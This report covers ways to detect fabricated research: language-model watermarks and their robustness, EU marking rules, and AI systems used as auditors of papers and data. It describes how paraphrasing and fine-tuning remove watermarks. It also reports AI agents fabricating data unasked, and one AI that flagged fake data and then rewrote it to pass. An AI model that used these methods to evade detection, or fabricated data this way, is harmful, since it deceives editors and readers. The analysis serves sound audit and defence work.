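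Someone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. If the lists are equal in size, about 100 of 200 tokens in an unmarked text will be green, with a standard deviation of about 7. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would have 130 green tokens, which is more than four standard deviations above the average.

The examiner can calculate this false positive rate without knowing how people write, because the key divides the vocabulary at random. Ordinary text detectors don't have this guarantee. But a positive result shows only that a particular model probably helped to write the text. It does not show whether the text is true, or whether the author used the model to invent results or to translate a manuscript.

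### How well watermarks survive

Saito and colleagues tested five watermarks on text from Llama 3, an open language model. The table shows the percentage of texts each watermark's test caught at a false positive rate of 1%. The last two rows are for OpenAI's 2019 detector on unwatermarked text, first from the ordinary model and then from one trained with PUPPET, a method for making a model's output easier to detect.

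| Method | Answers to questions | News summaries | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 90 | 95 | 99 |
| K-SemStamp | 83 | 79 | 66 |
| EXP-Gumbel | 76 | 43 | 69 |
| Unigram | 38 | 59 | 84 |
| SynthID | 17 | 70 | 86 |
| No watermark | 83 | 59 | 11 |
| PUPPET | 100 | 97 | 85 |

All the watermarks used a toolkit's default settings, so these results may not apply to commercial versions. The news and essay comparisons used only 200 human texts each, so a 1% threshold depends on two of them.

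A stronger watermark is easier to detect but changes the text more. At strength 2 and an FPR of 0.1%, KGW detected 76% of the answers and 84% of the summaries. Raising the strength to 5 or 10 brought both figures close to 100%, but the output then overlapped less with human reference texts. On the summaries, the overlap score fell from 26.5 without a watermark to 25.3 at strength 5 and 22.1 at strength 10.

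Rewriting weakens the KGW signal because whether a token counts as green or red depends on the token before it. Suppose 65% of the tokens in a marked text are green, and a paraphrase changes this pairing for half of all tokens. Those tokens are then green only half the time, so the overall share falls to 57.5%. In a 200-token text, that is 115 green tokens, which about one unmarked text in 50 would reach by chance. In an 800-token text, the same share would be more than four standard deviations above the average for unmarked text, as 65% is in a 200-token text.

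In Saito and colleagues' experiment, Dipper, an automatic paraphraser from 2023, sharply lowered the AUROC of all five watermark tests, by up to 49.2 percentage points. A fall of that size would leave any of the five at about 50%, no better than guessing. Nobody had tuned Dipper against these watermarks.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that no watermark can withstand every attacker without noticeably lowering the text's quality. Their attacker, who can judge quality, makes small random changes to a text and keeps only those that leave it as good. After enough changes, the text resembles a random choice from all the good responses to the original prompt. A watermark test with a low FPR must leave most such responses unflagged, so it probably won't flag this one. The attacker needs neither the key nor knowledge of the watermarking method.

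The proof assumes that the attacker can judge quality reliably, and that a series of small, acceptable changes can lead from the marked text to most other good responses. These assumptions are least plausible when only a few responses are acceptable, but a watermark is also hard to embed in such cases. The result does not rule out watermarks that catch people who don't try to remove them. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues tried the attack on three published text watermarks and removed all three with little loss of quality.

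### Training a model to be detectable

PUPPET trains a generator to make its output easier for a detector to flag, whereas a forger would make it harder. For each prompt, the model writes five responses. A detector scores how machine-like each one is, and a separate measure scores its quality. PUPPET combines the two scores and trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring response over the lowest. Training took one to two hours on one graphics processor, not counting the time to generate and score the responses.

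The detector's AUROC on essays rose from 87.0% to 99.3%, and an AI judge rated the trained model's essays higher. The same paraphraser lowered PUPPET's average AUROC by only 1.2 points. Saito and colleagues suggest that the model learned sentence structures and stylistic habits that survive rewording, but they did not test this.

PUPPET may help with models whose developers release the weights because it changes the weights themselves, whereas anyone running a downloaded copy can leave out KGW, which acts while the model is choosing words. But a forger with the weights can also train the model further, an attack that Dipper does not represent. StealthRL's training, for example, almost completely defeated the same OpenAI detector.

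PUPPET's FPR also can't be calculated the way a watermark's can. A person whose style resembles the trained model's could be wrongly flagged, so the provider has to measure how often this happens. The benefit is mostly limited to the detector used in training. When Saito and colleagues checked the same models with MAGE's classifier, its average AUROC was 0.7 points lower than before training.

### The EU marking duty

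Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate or manipulate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way. Hamit (2026) reports in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* that the duty began on 2 August 2026, and that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The duty applies to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output, but not to content made before August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

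Mondaq's *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Are Now Live* (2026) explains that the marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable where technically feasible. The feasibility condition is important for text because paraphrasing badly damaged the five watermarks. A voluntary code of practice sets out ways to comply, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) notes that the duty also binds providers that have not signed, which must show that their own methods meet it.

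The European Commission exempts some industrial uses from this duty, as well as AI systems that only assist with standard editing. It also appears to exclude source code, short sequences of numbers and output that only machines will read. A separate duty requires a visible label on AI-generated text about matters of public interest, including science, unless a person has reviewed its substance and takes editorial responsibility. A journal article could therefore contain watermarked text without a visible label.

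Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic will watermark text from future Claude models. The company says the watermark adds no hidden characters, has no practical effect on quality and cannot identify the user or conversation. Critics argue that influencing a model's word choices must make its writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replies that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the threshold is set at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

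Even if every provider in the EU complies, a missing watermark does not prove that a person wrote the text, because the author could have used another generator. Suppose 2% of texts are machine-written fakes, 60% of these come from watermarked models, and the test catches 90% of those. The probability that a text without a detectable watermark is fake is then about 0.9%. If forgers switch to models without watermarks, it stays at 2%. Numbers calculated by an ordinary script also carry no watermark, even if a watermarked model wrote the script, so the marking duty does little to help someone examine a trial's data.

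## Using AI systems as auditors

Examiners who ask for raw records soon have more material than they can read. AI systems can read far more, so an editor could check every submission instead of only the odd-looking ones. But forgers can use the same systems. A language model used as an auditor also needs measured true and false positive rates, like any other test.

### What an AI auditor adds

The most obvious benefit of using AI systems as auditors is scale. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a check of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to papers that don't exist. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University used AI to separate invented references from real ones with formatting differences, such as shortened titles. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 had an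 invented reference, compared with one in 2,828 from 2023. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 18 of the 30 references in one paper on urinary surgery were fabricated.

An invented reference shows that nobody checked the reference list, but the experiment may still be real. A forger can pass a reference check by looking up each reference before submitting. Journals are also slow to act on flagged papers. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*, reports that journals had corrected or retracted only 1.6% of them, and none because of the references.

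A language model can also compare documents. Mo and colleagues suggest comparing each trial's registered plan with its published paper. The COMPare project did this by hand for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that the papers added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without disclosing it. Nobody has yet automated the comparison on a large scale. A model could list the differences for a person to check against both documents.

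A model may flag an implausible combination that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a pregnancy test for a patient recorded as male. Such open-ended checks are useful, but an examiner can't look up their false positive rate, so someone has to measure it by running the model on authentic files and counting the problems it flags.

Using two models does not replace this measurement. *Retractions Revisited* (2026) used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to sort 16,663 retraction notices by whether they described fraud. The two models disagreed on only 297 notices (1.8%), and a third model settled those. Models that agree this closely could still be making the same mistakes.

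### One system in both roles

In Kohane's anecdote, published in *NEJM AI*, the same AI program flagged the invented citation data and then wrote the version that passed. That version kept the striking correlation and very small p-value, so it still served the forger's purpose.

This is an anecdote, and Kohane does not mention testing the program on authentic data. If it also finds anomalies in most real datasets, its first verdict was weak evidence even before the adaptation. The experiment by Taloni, Coco and colleagues is better evidence because it measured how much forensic failures decreased when a model received instructions based on them. An auditor that explains its flags in detail gives a forger the same kind of instructions.

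The program's initial refusal gave little protection. *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark of requests for help with research misconduct, found that models that reliably refuse an open request may comply with a covert version of it. An AI system may also fabricate data without being asked. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) summarises a benchmark of 33 scenarios in which an AI agent can finish its task only through misconduct. Removing explicit pressure to finish reduced undisclosed fabrication, but the agents still generated synthetic data. Examiners therefore can't rely on refusals to keep fabricated data out of the files they receive.

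More generally, training a model against its own auditor can teach it to conceal faults instead of avoiding them.

### Finding errors

Several benchmarks measure how well language models find mistakes in papers. *FLAWS* (2025) used language models to insert errors into peer-reviewed papers, each error serious enough to invalidate a key claim. The best model, GPT-5, identified the error in only 39.1% of 713 cases when allowed ten guesses per paper.

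The SPOT benchmark uses authors' own mistakes, later acknowledged by them or in a retraction notice. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested their system on 29 SPOT errors in equations and proofs. The system divides a paper into segments, gives the harder ones more computing time, and has separate AI agents examine them. It found 26 errors (89.7%), while the underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16 (55.2%) in a single reading. The best result in the original SPOT study was 21.1%, but its scoring was stricter, so newer models account for only part of the improvement.

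The test contained 29 errors, so the system's true success rate could be between about 74% and 96%. The test also gives no false positive rate, since every paper in it contained a known error. False alarms would be difficult to score anyway, because the papers may also contain unrecorded errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), which introduced SPOT, acknowledges this and recommends that experts check whatever a model flags.

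Authors' opinions give some idea of how common false alarms are. Google offered the system to authors before they submitted to two computer science conferences, and it reviewed more than 4,700 papers. Of the 733 authors who answered a survey at the larger conference, 35% said it had found a theoretical error that took over an hour to fix. But only 65% rated its feedback as mostly or entirely factual, and authors often reported that it had marked correct arguments as wrong. Authors can dismiss a false alarm quickly because they know their own work, but an editor would have to investigate it.

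Running a model repeatedly finds more errors but also produces more possible problems for a person to check. In an example by Jayaram and colleagues, each run lists ten possible problems and has a 10% chance of catching a critical error. A person would have to read about 100 possible problems, from ten runs, to find one critical error.

These benchmarks measure whether a model can find errors, which is a different task from finding fabricated data. A forger who invents plausible data and analyses them correctly leaves no error to find, and an honest paper may contain several.

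### Recognising template text

Paper mills often produce manuscripts from templates, changing the disease or the gene and keeping the sentences. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a classifier to recognise this kind of text in titles and abstracts, using 2,202 retracted paper mill papers and the same number of presumably genuine ones. The classifier flagged 261,245 (9.9%) of 2,647,471 cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024.

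The classifier caught 87% of paper-mill papers in each of two validation sets, but it wrongly flagged 4.4% of other papers in one set and 0.9% in the other. If 10% of cancer papers came from paper mills, about 31% of its flags would be false at the higher rate and about 8% at the lower one.

The two rates may not apply to ordinary papers. Scancar and colleagues wanted controls that were unlikely to come from mills, so they chose papers from four leading journals, from Nordic institutions and from highly cited Taiwanese researchers. Honest papers in less prominent journals may have more formulaic abstracts. Scancar and colleagues cite an estimate that 3% of papers in biology and medicine come from mills. If the share in cancer research were also 3%, the classifier's total would imply that it flagged about 7.5% of genuine papers and that about three-quarters of its flags were false.

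The classifier flagged 36% of cancer papers from Chinese institutions and 2% of those from US ones. Scancar and colleagues compare the mill papers it missed with the full validation set, but this doesn't show how often the classifier flags honest Chinese authors. Of the missed mill papers, 90% had first authors in China, compared with 47% of all validation papers, which gives Scancar and colleagues some reassurance that the classifier doesn't simply flag Chinese writing. But half of the validation papers were controls, and apparently few of those were Chinese, so roughly 90% of the mill papers must have had first authors in China. Chinese papers would therefore have made up about the same share of the misses even if the classifier ignored nationality. Measuring how often it flags honest Chinese authors would take a larger set of verified Chinese papers, which Scancar and colleagues suggest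 assembling.

Other evidence does connect template text with bad research. Earlier studies found 873 cancer papers with suspect gene sequences or cell lines, and the classifier flagged about 72% of them without seeing that information. Unusual mistakes that recur across papers can be an even clearer sign of a common source. Rock-Torcivia reports that James Heathers found the same few errors, including a misspelt mathematician's name, in about 200 papers.

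A paper mill can remove these traces by proofreading, or by having a language model write each abstract from scratch, without changing the invented results. The number of flagged papers stopped rising after 2022. Scancar and colleagues suggest that mills may have switched templates once generative AI became available, but that publishers' countermeasures or delays in listing recent papers could also explain it.

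### Recognising fabricated results

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested AI reviewers on papers about experiments that nobody had run. GPT-5 wrote the papers, and three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed them. The researchers based the acceptance threshold on the models' scores for 200 real submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that accepted 32% of papers that year. At a threshold meant to match this rate, the reviewers accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how the papers presented their results. At a slightly lower threshold, they accepted between 49% and 82%.

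The reviewers often accepted papers they had questioned. The model o3 raised integrity concerns about 26% to 51% of the fabricated papers, depending on the presentation, but scored 26% to 52% of those high enough for acceptance.

Jiang and colleagues also gave the models 50 real ICLR submissions and 50 fabricated papers and asked them directly whether each paper contained fabricated or unsupported material. The models answered either as part of a full review or as their only task.

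| Model and task | TPR | FPR | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Flagged paper is fabricated, at a base rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, full review | 0.82 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 3.6% |
| o3, detection only | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.2 | 2.3% |
| o4-mini, full review | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0% |
| o4-mini, detection only | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.9 | 1.7% |
| GPT-4.1, full review | 0 | 0 | No flags | No flags |
| GPT-4.1, detection only | 0.24 | 0.12 | 2.0 | 3.9% |

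GPT-4.1's ratio of 2.0 comes from 12 fabricated papers and six real ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The o3 result in full reviews is more reliable, but a flag from o3 would still barely change an editor's opinion. The fakes were also unadapted, because the generator had no information about the reviewers and received no feedback from them.

Adding reviewers would not necessarily help. Jiang and colleagues prove that averaging the scores of more independent reviewers makes the decision more consistent, but the decision may be consistently wrong. Suppose that reviewers' scores for a convincing fake paper are normally distributed around 7.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the acceptance threshold is 7. A single reviewer would accept the paper 69% of the time. Averaging three reviewers' scores would raise the acceptance rate to 81%, and averaging nine would raise it to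 93%.

OpenAI has since released several generations of more capable models, and the SPOT results suggest that newer models read papers more carefully. Nobody appears to have repeated the *BadScientist* experiment with 2026 models and published the results, so it is unknown how much better they would do.

Specialised detectors can do better than general reviewers on fakes like those in their training data. The results-table detector by Huang and colleagues did so on papers written by GPT-4o, but its flags were much less reliable on papers by a newer model. It also detected tables more easily when a model had written them from a simple request than when the model had first received abstracts of related papers. A forger who makes a little more effort may therefore be harder to catch, even without testing the fakes against the detector.

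Most published measurements on training data concern contamination with benchmark questions, and few benchmarks appear to test whether AI auditors can find fabricated records. Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup May 22, 2026* (2026) describes a study by Gibson and colleagues of two public datasets, on stroke and diabetes, that researchers have widely used to build clinical prediction models. Gibson and colleagues could not verify that either dataset was authentic and found evidence that both were probably simulated or fabricated. An AI auditor could search the literature for every paper that uses such a dataset, but only the people who supplied the data can produce the original patient records.

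### An audit of 1,000 files

Suppose an examiner uses an AI auditor to screen 1,000 files. Twenty are fake, and the makers of ten of those adapted their generators to the auditor. The TPR is 0.90 for unadapted fakes and 0.05 for adapted ones, and the FPR is 0.05. On average, the results are:

| Files | Number | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 980 | 49 | 931 |
| Unadapted fakes | 10 | 9 | 1 |
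| Adapted fakes | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 58.5 | 941.5 |

The auditor flags about 58 files, of which nine or ten (about 16%) are fake. It misses more than half of all the fake files.

An examiner who doesn't know about the adaptation would estimate the share of fakes as (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 1%, when the true share is 2%. In an audit of this size, chance alone can move the estimate by about 1.6 percentage points either way, so the examiner would have no reason to notice the error. A larger audit would not correct the error but would make the examiner more confident in the wrong estimate, which would usually fall between 0.8% and 1.2% with 100,000 files in the same proportions.

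To correct the estimate, the examiner needs to know both the TPR for adapted fakes and what proportion of forgers have adapted. The same number of flags is consistent with a 1% share of fakes if no forgers have adapted, 2% if half have and 4% if three-quarters have. The examiner should report 1% as the estimate if nobody has adapted and show how it rises under other assumptions.

A second auditor with different weaknesses could catch some of the adapted fakes. Suppose it flags half of all fakes, adapted or not, and 5% of authentic files, independently of the first. If the examiner follows up on a flag from either auditor, the two together catch about 15 of the 20 fakes, compared with nine or ten for the first alone. They also flag about 96 authentic files instead of 49, so the examiner has to question about 47 more honest authors to catch about five more forgers. A second copy of the same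 model might miss the same fakes and add mostly false positives.

### A procedure for AI-assisted audits

An examiner can reduce these problems by limiting what the AI auditor decides and by measuring its performance during the audit:

1. Use AI for triage. Its flags determine which files people examine first, and never lead directly to a rejection or an accusation.
2. Withhold some tests from anyone who prepares or adapts the files, including any AI system that helps them. Selecting tests at random for each file makes them harder to anticipate.
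3. Mix known fakes, called seeds, into the files, both unadapted and adapted. The people who assess the flags should not know which files are seeds.
4. Use auditors with different weaknesses, such as a statistical test, a language model and a search of outside records. Check on the seeds whether they miss the same ones.
5. Request raw evidence for flagged files and for a random sample of those that passed. Signed instrument files are useful where they exist.
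6. Have a person decide each case after the author has seen the evidence and had a chance to reply.

*FLAWS* is a useful model for making seeds because it inserted specific faults into real papers and was designed to avoid artifacts that would give the faults away. An examiner could do the same with patient records whose authenticity is well established. Seeds from several generators are better than seeds from one, since a TPR measured on a single generator may not apply to others. More seeds also give a more precise estimate. If the auditor flags five of 100 adapted seeds, its true TPR for that kind of fake is probably between 2% and 11%. The examiner should keep a list of the seeds and remove them afterwards, so that none enters a publication or a systematic review.

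Only the random sample in step 5 can reveal fakes that every auditor missed. In the example, 941 files pass, and about ten of them are fake. A sample of 50 would include at least one fake about 44% of the time, and a sample of 200 about 92% of the time. The examiner has to compare the sampled files with outside records, because the same auditor would probably pass the fakes again.

Mo and colleagues recommend a similar order for systematic reviews, with quick automatic checks on every study first, then detailed human assessment of those that raise concerns. For the detailed stage, they describe INSPECT-SR, a tool with 21 checks for clinical trials. Researchers reviewing the drug ivermectin used another checklist, which included registration, ethics approval and the plausibility of the results. They excluded more than 40% of the candidate trials, which materially changed the conclusions. A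 trial could fail for poor reporting, so the excluded trials were not necessarily fabricated, but reviewers can decide not to rely on a study without proving misconduct.

The right of reply can conflict with keeping tests secret. Three journals use Scancar and colleagues' classifier to screen submissions and don't tell authors about a flag, so that paper mills can't adapt their templates. They reject a paper only after people have found serious integrity problems. Not telling authors is reasonable as long as a flag leads only to closer scrutiny. Once an editor intends to act, the editor should show the author the specific evidence, such as repeated rows or patients missing from the hospital's records, because an honest author can answer that evidence but can't usefully answer a classifier's score.

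In the example, 49 of the 58 flagged files come from honest authors, so a request for data should not imply guilt. Jiang and colleagues warn that false flags may fall more often on people whose writing differs from the norm, including non-native English speakers, and that checking flags adds unpaid work for reviewers. They recommend recording every AI input and output, and tracking false positives and the results of appeals. They would also require a senior reviewer to approve a flagged paper before a conference accepts it, so that AI reviewers cannot raise a concern and then accept the paper themselves.
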